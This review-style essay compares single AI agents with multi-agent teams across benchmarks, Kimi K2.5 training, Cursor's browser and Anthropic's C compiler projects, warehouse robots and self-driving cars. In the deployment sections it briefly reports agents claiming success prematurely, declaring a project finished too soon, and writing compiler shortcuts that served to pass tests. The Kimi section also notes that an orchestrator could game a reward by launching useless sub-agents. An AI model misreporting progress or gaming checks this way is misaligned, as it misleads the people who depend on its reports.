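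The financial questions divide naturally into parts. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, but explored none in depth. The orchestrator gave news, filings and business operations to different agents and combined their findings. Crafting is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

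The orchestrator probably contributed less to the financial result than the rise from 0.349 to 0.631 suggests. The independent team reached about 0.55 without exchanging messages, which is around 70 per cent of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from having three agents look into each question. Joining their answers may also have covered more of the points on the marking scheme.

The fall to 0.170 in crafting is extreme for a similar reason. The independent team had no way to choose between its agents' answers, and a team that voted might have lost less. But every kind of team did at least 39 per cent worse than the single agent at crafting, so the lack of a way to choose can't explain the whole loss.

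The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues report that they matched all designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their settings allowed a single agent ten steps and the three sub-agents of a centralised team up to 45 in total. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate (0.466 and 0.463), but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

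If the teams did have larger budgets, their losses in crafting are stronger evidence against teamwork. Their gain in financial analysis is weaker evidence for it, because a single agent with three times the budget might have closed part of the gap.

### Two measures of error

The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often as a single agent.

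The ordinary measure of errors is the task-level ratio,

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks completed. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates give (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

The larger figures come from the execution traces, which record everything the agents wrote during a run. These figures estimate, in tokens, how much extra work coordination failures caused. One mistake can waste a lot of work and still ruin only one task, or none if a later step corrects it. When the statistical analysis included the other coordination measures, the trace measure was not significantly related to success.

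Both measures favour some kind of checking. Centralised teams left out information they needed in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams. But more communication was not always better. Agents in hybrid teams misread messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of shared information in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams.

### The 45 per cent threshold

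Kim and colleagues also derived a rule that using a team is worthwhile only if a single agent completes less than about 45 per cent of the tasks. A good single agent leaves little room for improvement, and the team's messages still use up part of its budget.

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

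0.040 − 0.236 · p,

where p is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at p = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

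The second number is also uncertain. Its p-value, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance, rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but a different term is the one that passes both of their stricter tests. That term shows that scores are higher on tasks that single agents do well on, which would be true even if teams made no difference.

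The full formula explains about 37 per cent of the variation in scores on configurations held out of the fit (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that includes only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. Each of these measures takes only five values, one per design, which makes their effects hard to separate.

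On the software and command-line benchmarks, Kim and colleagues report that the rule held in 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams in their results gives the same figure, 15 out of 16. But these benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so one task moves a score by five percentage points, and a typical 95 per cent interval extends 20 points either way. The best of four such noisy scores will often beat a low single-agent score and rarely beat a high one, even if teams make no difference.

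Some of the individual gaps are too large to dismiss. On software repair, GPT-5 nano scored 5 per cent alone and 35 per cent in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70 per cent alone but only 30 to 55 per cent in the four kinds of team. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two coding models working together performed worse than one alone.

The strongest models in the main analysis were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. In a follow-up on web research, Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, which still did better in teams:

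| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The formula predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, but that team wasn't best for any of them. Gemini 3 Flash was also tested on the two 20-task benchmarks. It scored 80 per cent on software repair both alone and in its best team. On command-line tasks, it scored 60 per cent alone and 55 per cent in its best team. The model gained from teamwork on a task that was hard for it, but not on tasks it already did well. This fits the direction of the rule, though not its exact threshold.

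The study later appeared in a journal as Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The new title is fair for tasks that models have nearly mastered, but it doesn't mean that teams will stop being useful, because people will presumably keep giving better models harder work.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela controlled a narrower budget, the tokens that a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team on two sets of questions that require several facts, using four models and budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and question sets. The sequential team plans the steps and passes results from one agent to the next, and the ensemble picks one of several independent answers.

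| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led debate by three percentage points and the ensemble by more than eight. At 10,000, it led both by less than one. This suggests that debate and the ensemble trailed mainly because splitting a small budget left each agent too few tokens. The sequential team stayed about four points behind, so passing partial results along seems to hurt performance even with a larger budget.

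Teams led at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. The budget also excludes prompts and final answers, so a team that calls the model several times can probably do some of its work in text that doesn't count. A team regained the lead in one other case, the heavily corrupted text described earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the one notable exception among the models. On the harder set of questions, with 5,000 tokens, it scored 0.470 in debate and 0.419 alone. Asking the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 0.455, so most of the gap came from how the single agent used its budget.

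The budgets were upper limits, so agents could use fewer tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used between 200 and 300 when working alone and about twice as many in a sequential team, but it was still more accurate alone.

The two designs also failed on partly different questions. Of 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both designs answered 265 correctly, only the single agent answered another 124, and only the sequential team answered another 72. A judge that always picked the right answer when either design found it would have scored 39 per cent, compared with 33 for the single agent and 29 for the team. The team considered roughly twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped it find answers that the single agent missed. But it also drifted from the question, and in 23 cases it found the right answer and then left it out of its final reply.

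### One agent that plays every role

A single agent can also keep a team's division of labour by taking on each role in turn. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one agent does this in a single conversation, receiving each role's instructions when it reaches that role. Unlike separate agents, it can read everything it wrote in earlier roles.

Using a single conversation can also save money. The language model can reuse its key-value cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, whereas separate agents may each have to process the same background again.

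The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with procedures designed by two automatic methods, AFlow and OneFlow. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
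| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

A single agent matched or slightly beat the separate agents with OneFlow, which favours short procedures with few agents, but scored up to 3.7 points lower than them with AFlow's longer procedures. The text carried forward from every earlier role may have distracted the single agent, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

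The procedure itself still helped. On the reading benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 66.2 when it answered directly, 78.9 when it reasoned step by step, and 81.7 when it followed OneFlow's procedure as a single agent. A task can therefore be divided into steps without being divided among agents, and in these tests most of the benefit came from the steps.

The savings are less certain. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers calculated the cost of each run by assuming an ideal cache. On the several-facts benchmark, AFlow would then cost $0.53 instead of $1.44. When they measured a real cache with an open model, Qwen-3 8B, AFlow took 53.5 seconds per problem instead of 55.0, and OneFlow became slightly slower.

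A single agent can't imitate a team whose members use different models. A mixed team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on the reading benchmark, which was better than any team of only GPT-4o mini but worse than the best team of only Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 87.5. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator, every mixture also did worse than a team of only the stronger model.

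### How many agents, and who leads them

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on building web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell to a minimum at around eight agents, then rose. They call this minimum the empirical optimum.

Minimizing the average tokens per agent is an odd goal, because the customer wants one application however many agents build it. Suppose a project needs 64 units of tokens for shared planning, and each agent uses 10 units plus one for every team member, including itself. With n agents, the total is 64 + 10n + n², and the average per agent is 64/n + 10 + n. The average is lowest with eight agents, at 26 units, but together they use 208 units, while a single agent would use 75. In the real experiment, total tokens also rose with every increase in team size. Wu and colleagues did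 not measure quality as they varied the number of agents, so their curve can't show whether larger teams built better applications.

The paper measures the quality of work by its own structured team, in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. Across five applications, the team completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 per cent for Claude Code, the single-agent baseline. The team took 214.5 seconds on average, and Claude Code took 159.7. The two systems appear to have used similar numbers of tokens on average, but those averages are doubtful. For one application, the paper lists 1,174 tokens for each system, far too few to write the 861 and 1,070 lines of working code it also lists.

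Kim and colleagues measured success with teams of one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debate among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They also fitted a curve to the number of turns, which predicts 157 turns for ten agents compared with about seven for a single agent. The prediction for ten agents is extrapolated from much smaller teams, so the exact figure matters less than the increase.

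The choice of orchestrator can matter as much as the number of agents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems in eight kinds of task, including downloading files, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. Every orchestrator could use the same pool of smaller models as sub-agents. It had to delegate because it received only part of the material and could not use tools or answer by itself.

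GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5, and Qwen3-30B came last with 25.2. A language-model judge gave the lowest ratings overall to combining the sub-agents' results, below dividing the task and assigning the parts. Running more sub-agents at once didn't always save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number.

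These results don't show that a team beats a single agent on an equal budget. The single agents came from the pool of smaller models, and Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 alone. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in both roles, scoring 23.8 alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator. As an orchestrator it could also call on other models, while the single agent got no matching increase in budget. It still scored lower as an orchestrator than alone on file downloads (34.3 compared with 40.1) and on diagnosing failures (2.0 compared with 3.2).

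Holding the orchestrator fixed gives a better test of running sub-agents in parallel. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, the parallel system had a clear advantage on only two of the four tasks, which involved reading many documents and writing long texts. It scored 38.7 on wide web searches and 10.0 on diagnosing failures, while a system that ran its sub-agents one after another scored 38.6 and 10.7.

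Gao and colleagues then gave the orchestrator notes from earlier runs, including advice on procedures and on what each sub-agent model did well. The diagnosis score rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Of the three kinds of notes, the profiles of the sub-agent models helped most. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so they might help less on new kinds of work. Still, the gain suggests that orchestrators lack useful information about their own teams, and training is the obvious way to provide it.

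### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) asks whether current training produces agents that can collaborate flexibly, and points out that few benchmarks test this. One large attempt to train for such collaboration is Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters that can launch and direct a swarm of sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a method in which only the orchestrator learns, while the sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator receives their replies as it would search results or other facts about the world.

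For each task, the orchestrator makes several attempts. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The reward for an attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents. Without it, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself and never learn when delegation would help. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed sub-tasks. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

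The method also limits time instead of total work. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch four sub-agents, which then take 5, 7, 9 and 12 steps at the same time. The total is 1 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 12 = 34 steps, but the stage lasts only as long as its slowest sub-agent, so it counts as 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps. For a task with several stages,

critical steps = the sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest sub-agent's steps).

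This encourages an even division of work. If the orchestrator split the same 33 sub-agent steps into 9, 8, 8 and 8, the stage would count as 10 instead of 13. Adding a fifth sub-agent to the original split would leave the count at 13 if it took 12 steps or fewer, but its tokens would still cost money.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent as a single agent and 78.4 per cent as a swarm. A single agent that cleared old material from its context as it worked scored 74.9 per cent, 3.5 points below the swarm, so most of the gain doesn't require a swarm. Sub-agents may help partly in the same way, because each starts with a fresh context and returns a short reply. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 per cent and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

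Because the limit applies to critical steps, the swarm can do far more total work than a single agent under the same limit. These scores are good evidence that a swarm saves time on work that is easy to divide, but not that it uses tokens more efficiently.

The training doesn't seem to have made Kimi K2.5 a strong orchestrator in every setting. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, it came ninth of ten with an average of 32.8, although it ranked second, behind GPT-5.4, at diagnosing failures. In those tests it had to direct unfamiliar models and couldn't use tools itself. It may have learned habits that suit directing frozen copies of itself, or it may be a weaker model than those ranked above it.

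### Training the whole team

Kimi Team give two reasons for not training the sub-agents along with the orchestrator: credit assignment and instability. To see how serious the first problem can be, suppose a task succeeds only if all four of its sub-agents do, and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The task then fails in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4 per cent of attempts. In a failed attempt, an average of 0.4 / 0.344 = 1.16 sub-agents make a mistake. If all four received the same low reward, about 71 per cent of those low rewards would go to sub-agents that had done their jobs correctly.

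Freezing the sub-agents avoids this and gives the orchestrator a stable team to learn about. But frozen sub-agents can't learn to write more useful replies or to ask for missing information. The volleyball controller HCSP, for example, improved further when its designers unfroze its skills one at a time.

*MAPoRL* (2025) trained a whole team of language models together. Several models answer a question separately, discuss it and revise their answers, and all of them learn from a score that covers both the final answer and the quality of the discussion. The paper found that training the models individually was not enough to make them collaborate well, but training them together improved their joint results, including in subjects not used for training.

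*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) directly compares frozen sub-agents with sub-agents that learn. Its team has a main agent that plans and sub-agents that use tools, with separate weights for the two roles. The method compares each role's results with the average for that role over repeated attempts, which gives the sub-agents their own learning signal. On three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, the jointly trained team did better than both a trained single agent and a team in which only the main agent learned.

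That result is evidence against freezing sub-agents as a general rule, but Kimi Team's choice may still have been right, since joint training may be harder to keep stable in a much larger model. It's also unclear why the jointly trained team won. Its sub-agents, unlike the frozen ones, had extra practice on the benchmark's kind of task, which might have helped even without the main agent learning alongside them. To separate the effect of practice from that of joint learning, researchers would need to test a third team whose sub-agents first train on their own sub-tasks for the same number of steps, then stay frozen while the main agent learns.

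## Observations of deployed systems

Companies run teams of coding agents for weeks and fleets of robots for years, on jobs much larger than most benchmarks. Their accounts show how a design handles crashes, queues and changing demand, which simulations often leave out. These accounts can show that a design works at a certain size, but they rarely include a control group, so they seldom show that another design would have done worse. Few operators can afford to run two matched warehouses on different controllers. Companies also choose which results to publish.

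### Cursor's browser project

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. In January 2026, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described how he and his colleagues at Cursor used hundreds of agents to write a web browser. The browser was a research project and was never meant to be a product. Lin's longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains how the design changed during the project.

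Lin started with a single agent, which wrote a plan for a browser engine and then worked through it while he told it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the plan and reported success far too early.

The agents in his first team had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Even when the locks worked, most agents spent their time waiting, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three (one to three in the follow-up).

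Lin then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, and a change failed only if another agent had changed the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser.

Separate roles solved most of this. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to start another. The follow-up describes several versions. In an early one, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and an executor handed out the work, so each cycle took as long as its slowest worker and the plan could not change when problems appeared. Lin then combined planning and execution in one agent that ran continuously, and dropped the judge. That agent also had to review code, merge changes and decide when the job was finished. It stopped at random,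 did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project complete too soon.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide that part in the same way. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one written report, including any concerns or unexpected findings, to the planner that requested the task. The interface between worker and planner is therefore free text, which can carry information that the system's designers did not foresee.

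Lin also removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it and it quickly became a bottleneck. He also stopped requiring every change to leave the code free of errors, because a single typo could stop the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it. The system now tolerates a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a separate clean-up before any release. The earlier calculation about checks between steps counted only the extra work of checking, not the time agents in a large team spend waiting when everyone must pass the same check.

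The browser run lasted about a week. According to the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, with around 300 on each machine. Lin gives a peak rate of about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. The project had nearly 30,000 commits in all, so the average was below 180 an hour even if they all came from that week.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the structure, because the first single agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the later teams ran on OpenAI models, and Lin repeatedly rewrote the instructions. He concluded that the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that coordinated them. By his account, a single agent with the newer models could build a simple browser, but would have taken far too long to build a complete engine. The team therefore mainly saved time. Lin did not compare it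 with a single agent given the same number of tokens, a comparison the budget-matched tests did make.

The failures are more informative than the final success. Lin's team logged every message and action, so they could observe, without a control group, when agents were waiting for a lock or queuing for the integrator instead of writing code.

### What the agents built

When Cursor first released the browser's code, its automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and the software developer Simon Willison tried the browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reported a working window that displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, did not work because one of the agents had switched it off while the others were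 still building that part.

The agents had also imported outside libraries for jobs they were meant to do themselves, such as arranging the elements of a page. Lin blames his instructions for not specifying which libraries were allowed. He listed the forbidden ones for a later run.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, placing it in the bottom 5 per cent of the systems the company has measured. A typical change would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. The architecture scored 2.1 stars because its components were tightly coupled. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, so it has an interest in finding bad code, but it applies the same scoring model to its clients' software. The company did not test how well the browser displays pages.

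Dividing the work among agents had therefore not produced a well-divided program. This matters for the agents as well as anyone who later maintains the code. In a later run, they broke the single large program into many self-contained packages. They then spent far less time waiting for code to compile, and throughput rose several-fold. Herbert Simon's point about weak coupling applies to the product as much as to the team, since hundreds of agents can work separately only if the parts they work on are separate.

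### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's best-known project of this kind used fewer agents and no planner. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler |
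|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 |
| Who chose the tasks | Planners | Each agent for itself |
| Running time | About a week for the main run | Two weeks |
| Size of the program | Over a million lines | 100,000 lines |
| Tokens | 10 to 20 trillion (outside estimate) | About 2.1 billion |

The token estimate for the browser comes from the Software Improvement Group article, which does not explain how it was calculated. If it is roughly right, the browser took thousands of times as many tokens as the compiler for 10 to 30 times as much code (Software Improvement Group counted over three million lines in the browser). Part of that gap may come from failed experiments, and the two programs pose different problems, so the figures are not a fair measure of how many tokens planners add.

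Carlini's agents had equal roles and used locks, a combination that had failed at Cursor. It probably worked here because each lock covered only one task, whereas all the agents at Cursor needed the same file. Carlini's agents created a small lock file for each task, so two agents conflicted only when they wanted the same one, and the version-control system then made the second choose another. The compiler tests also provided a long list of separate failures that each agent could choose from and fix, which left little for a planner to do.

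This worked until the agents tried to compile Linux. Linux was effectively one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. His test program compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result failed to run, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had compiled, and further trials could narrow it down. Different agents could then work on different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and the agents needed another method to find those.

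This episode is closer to an experiment than anything in Cursor's account, because the agents, the model and the locks stayed the same. Extra agents were useless while the job was a single task and became useful again once Carlini found a way to divide it. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between financial analysis, which is easy to divide, and crafting in Minecraft, which is not.

Carlini also made his checks stricter as the project went on. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting such changes. Lin, by contrast, had relaxed his checks. Strict checks that would slow down hundreds of agents may be practical for a team of 16, though neither of them tested this.

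The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99 per cent of most test suites. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations switched off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls it a competent textbook design but found shortcuts that served to pass the tests, and he doubts that it would work well beyond them. The design follows a division into stages that compiler engineers settled on decades ago, so the agents did not have to discover a good division, which is often the hardest part of a new project.

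### Warehouse fleets

Amazon has the largest robot fleet with a public technical record. In mid-2025, it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots in more than 300 facilities. Its published work describes separate systems, some of them learned.

The planner has traditionally been simple. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* reports that the path planner in use at the time planned each robot's route separately, ignoring interactions between robots, because planning all the routes together would have taken too long. The researchers added a network that forecast delays across the floor for the next 60 seconds. In simulations of a sorting centre, giving these forecasts to the planner raised throughput by 4.4 per cent.

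*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, extends the forecasting with models trained on millions of hours of robot movements. The researchers built four models and had each predict the next 60 seconds of movement on seven floors it had not trained on. In the table, the position error is the average distance between the predicted and real routes after aligning their timing. The congestion error measures how far the predictions were off on the share of time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots.

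| Model | What it works from | Parameters | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | The 30 nearest robots and nearby parts of the floor | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | A network of locations that pass information to their neighbours | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
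| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

The robot-centric model had the smallest errors in both columns with about a ninth of the robot-floor model's parameters. This fits Qu and colleagues' theory that distant agents matter little, but the comparison was uneven because the robot-centric model trained on about five million robot-hours of data and the robot-floor model on only 700,000.

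A difference in tasks may explain why Amazon's image-floor model failed while Choe's convolutional network, which processed the whole map, did very well at path-finding. Choe's network only had to score locations, whereas Amazon's had to predict the movement of every robot, each of which occupied a single pixel.

DeepFleet learned by predicting what robots do under Amazon's existing software, so accurate forecasts do not show that it could control the robots better than that software. Even in the forecasts, a fixed rule prevents collisions. With the robot-centric model, a robot reserves the locations it needs and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them.

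Amazon's claims about DeepFleet's practical value are inconsistent. In its 2025 announcement, Amazon promised that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes a 10 per cent gain in efficiency as already achieved, with DeepFleet helping to assign tasks and route robots, but ends by describing congestion forecasts as the first use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The technical paper reports no trial of throughput or travel time and describes the applications as still in development. Without a published baseline, Amazon's claimed 10 per cent gain does not establish an advantage of one design over another.

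Other Amazon researchers have kept the classical planner and tuned it on the final outcome. Shelves in its warehouses stand in dense blocks, so robots often have to dig out the one they need. The planner can send the shelves in the way to another block, which adds traffic, or shuffle them within the block, which takes longer. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost,

α · (slides) + β · (lifts) + γ · (shelves sent away),

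where the three weights are numbers that engineers would normally set by hand. Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, adjust γ while the warehouse is running, along with a limit on the queues at workstations. Their method raises and lowers γ slightly in a slow wave that takes about 52 minutes. If throughput rises and falls with the wave, γ should be higher, and if throughput moves the opposite way, γ should be lower. The wave has to be slow because a change takes about four minutes to affect throughput.

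The planner stays separate and readable, but its settings change in response to the robot team's results. In simulation, this gave on average 5.0 per cent more throughput than fixed settings that engineers had tuned for a different floor or number of robots. When half the workstations closed partway through a run, the gain was 8.4 per cent.

Symbotic, another warehouse-automation company, has worked with MIT on a similar mix of learning and classical planning. In Zheng, Ma and colleagues' *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), a neural network chooses the order in which a classical planner finds the robots' paths. Like the winning Flatland planner, it finds them one at a time. The learned order raised simulated throughput by an average of 25 per cent over random orders, a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues note that learned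 methods have not generally replaced strong search-based planners.

Safety also depends on systems separate from the central planning software. Amazon's Hercules robots take their overall direction from that software, but Amazon says each one uses its own camera to tell people from shelves and other robots. At one Californian site, 25 to 30 people per shift wear vests that make robots slow down or go around them, according to Amazon. Operators have good reason to be cautious about replacing these systems with one network, because congestion or a collision can force a company to shut a whole warehouse for hours, as MIT News reports.

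### Self-driving cars

The longest public debate about modular and end-to-end design is over self-driving cars, and the companies' descriptions of their own systems show the two approaches converging. However, each car has its own controller, so driving provides no evidence about large joint action spaces.

Tesla went furthest towards a monolithic network. The 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. But in an October 2025 talk, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the network can also output readable intermediate results, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. The British company Wayve likewise trains one network to drive from sensor data. In 2025, Nissan announced plans to combine Wayve's software with its own collision-avoidance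 technology, which is based on lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance).

Waymo started with a modular design and moved toward end-to-end training. Its experimental model EMMA (2024) produced driving paths directly from camera images, but it required a lot of computation and did not use lidar or radar, which Waymo listed among its limitations. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo described a modular driving system whose parts exchange learned signals and can be trained together end to end. The system also keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

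Mobileye still defends a more modular design, in keeping with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for independent safeguards. It uses large learned networks, but it has developed camera perception separately from radar and lidar perception, and it applies explicit safe-distance rules to the car's plans.

Safety records cannot show which approach is best. Waymo has published the most detailed figures. In a peer-reviewed comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its researchers found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo's cars carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, drove in areas that the company had mapped in detail, and could ask remote staff for advice. Most of Tesla's mileage came from camera-based cars on all kinds of roads with a driver ready to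 take over, so its crash rates reflected the driver and the software together. A difference between the two records could come from the sensors, the routes or the supervision, even if both companies used the same network.

### A common pattern, and how reporting could create it

In all three fields, engineers surround learned components with simpler checks. Compilers and tests reject faulty code. Reservation rules keep robots apart from one another, and vests keep them away from people. Explicit rules or a validation layer can restrict a car's path. The parts inside those checks have become less strictly separated. Lin replaced a fixed plan with continuous written reports, Tokekar and colleagues used throughput to adjust a planner's settings, and Waymo lets training corrections pass between its modules.

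Selective publication could explain much of this pattern. A warehouse operator already has a planner that works, so its researchers mostly test learned additions to it and publish the ones that help. An operator that tried to replace its planner with a single network would have little reason to publish a failure and might keep a success secret. Cursor did describe its failed designs, but as steps towards one that worked. Companies may also use the checks more to satisfy insurers, regulators and worried customers than to improve performance, in which case the checks' popularity is weak evidence about which design scales better.

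A warehouse operator could provide better evidence without building a second site. The operator could switch between two controllers on randomly chosen days, keep the robots and safety systems the same, and publish the throughput for every day of the trial. Each switch would need a settling-in period, because the new controller would start with the congestion and shelf arrangement left by the old one.

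## Inspection and stress tests: legibility and brittleness

A safety check can stop a bad move, but engineers still have to work out why the controller chose it and what else might go wrong. Supporters of modular design expect both tasks to be easier with a modular controller. They argue that labelled interfaces let people understand the controller, whereas a network trained end to end may work well until a small change makes it fail without warning. Researchers have tested these claims by looking inside controllers and by breaking them on purpose.

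### Reading a message and finding a fault

When a robot in the ten-robot warehouse stops in an aisle for a minute, an engineer can open the log and find the message "lane blocked" from the traffic module to the route planner. Anyone can read that message, but to predict what the robot will do next, the engineer also has to know how the planner responds to it. Finding the fault is harder still, because the camera may have been dirty, the traffic module may have misjudged a clear image, or the planner may have overlooked a detour.

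Language-model teams make a good test case because their messages are usually in ordinary language. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience searched the records of such teams. After practising on examples with known answers, each independently marked the earliest step that someone could usefully correct. All three chose the same step in 73.88 per cent of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.90 per cent. Their agreement on the main type of failure had a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

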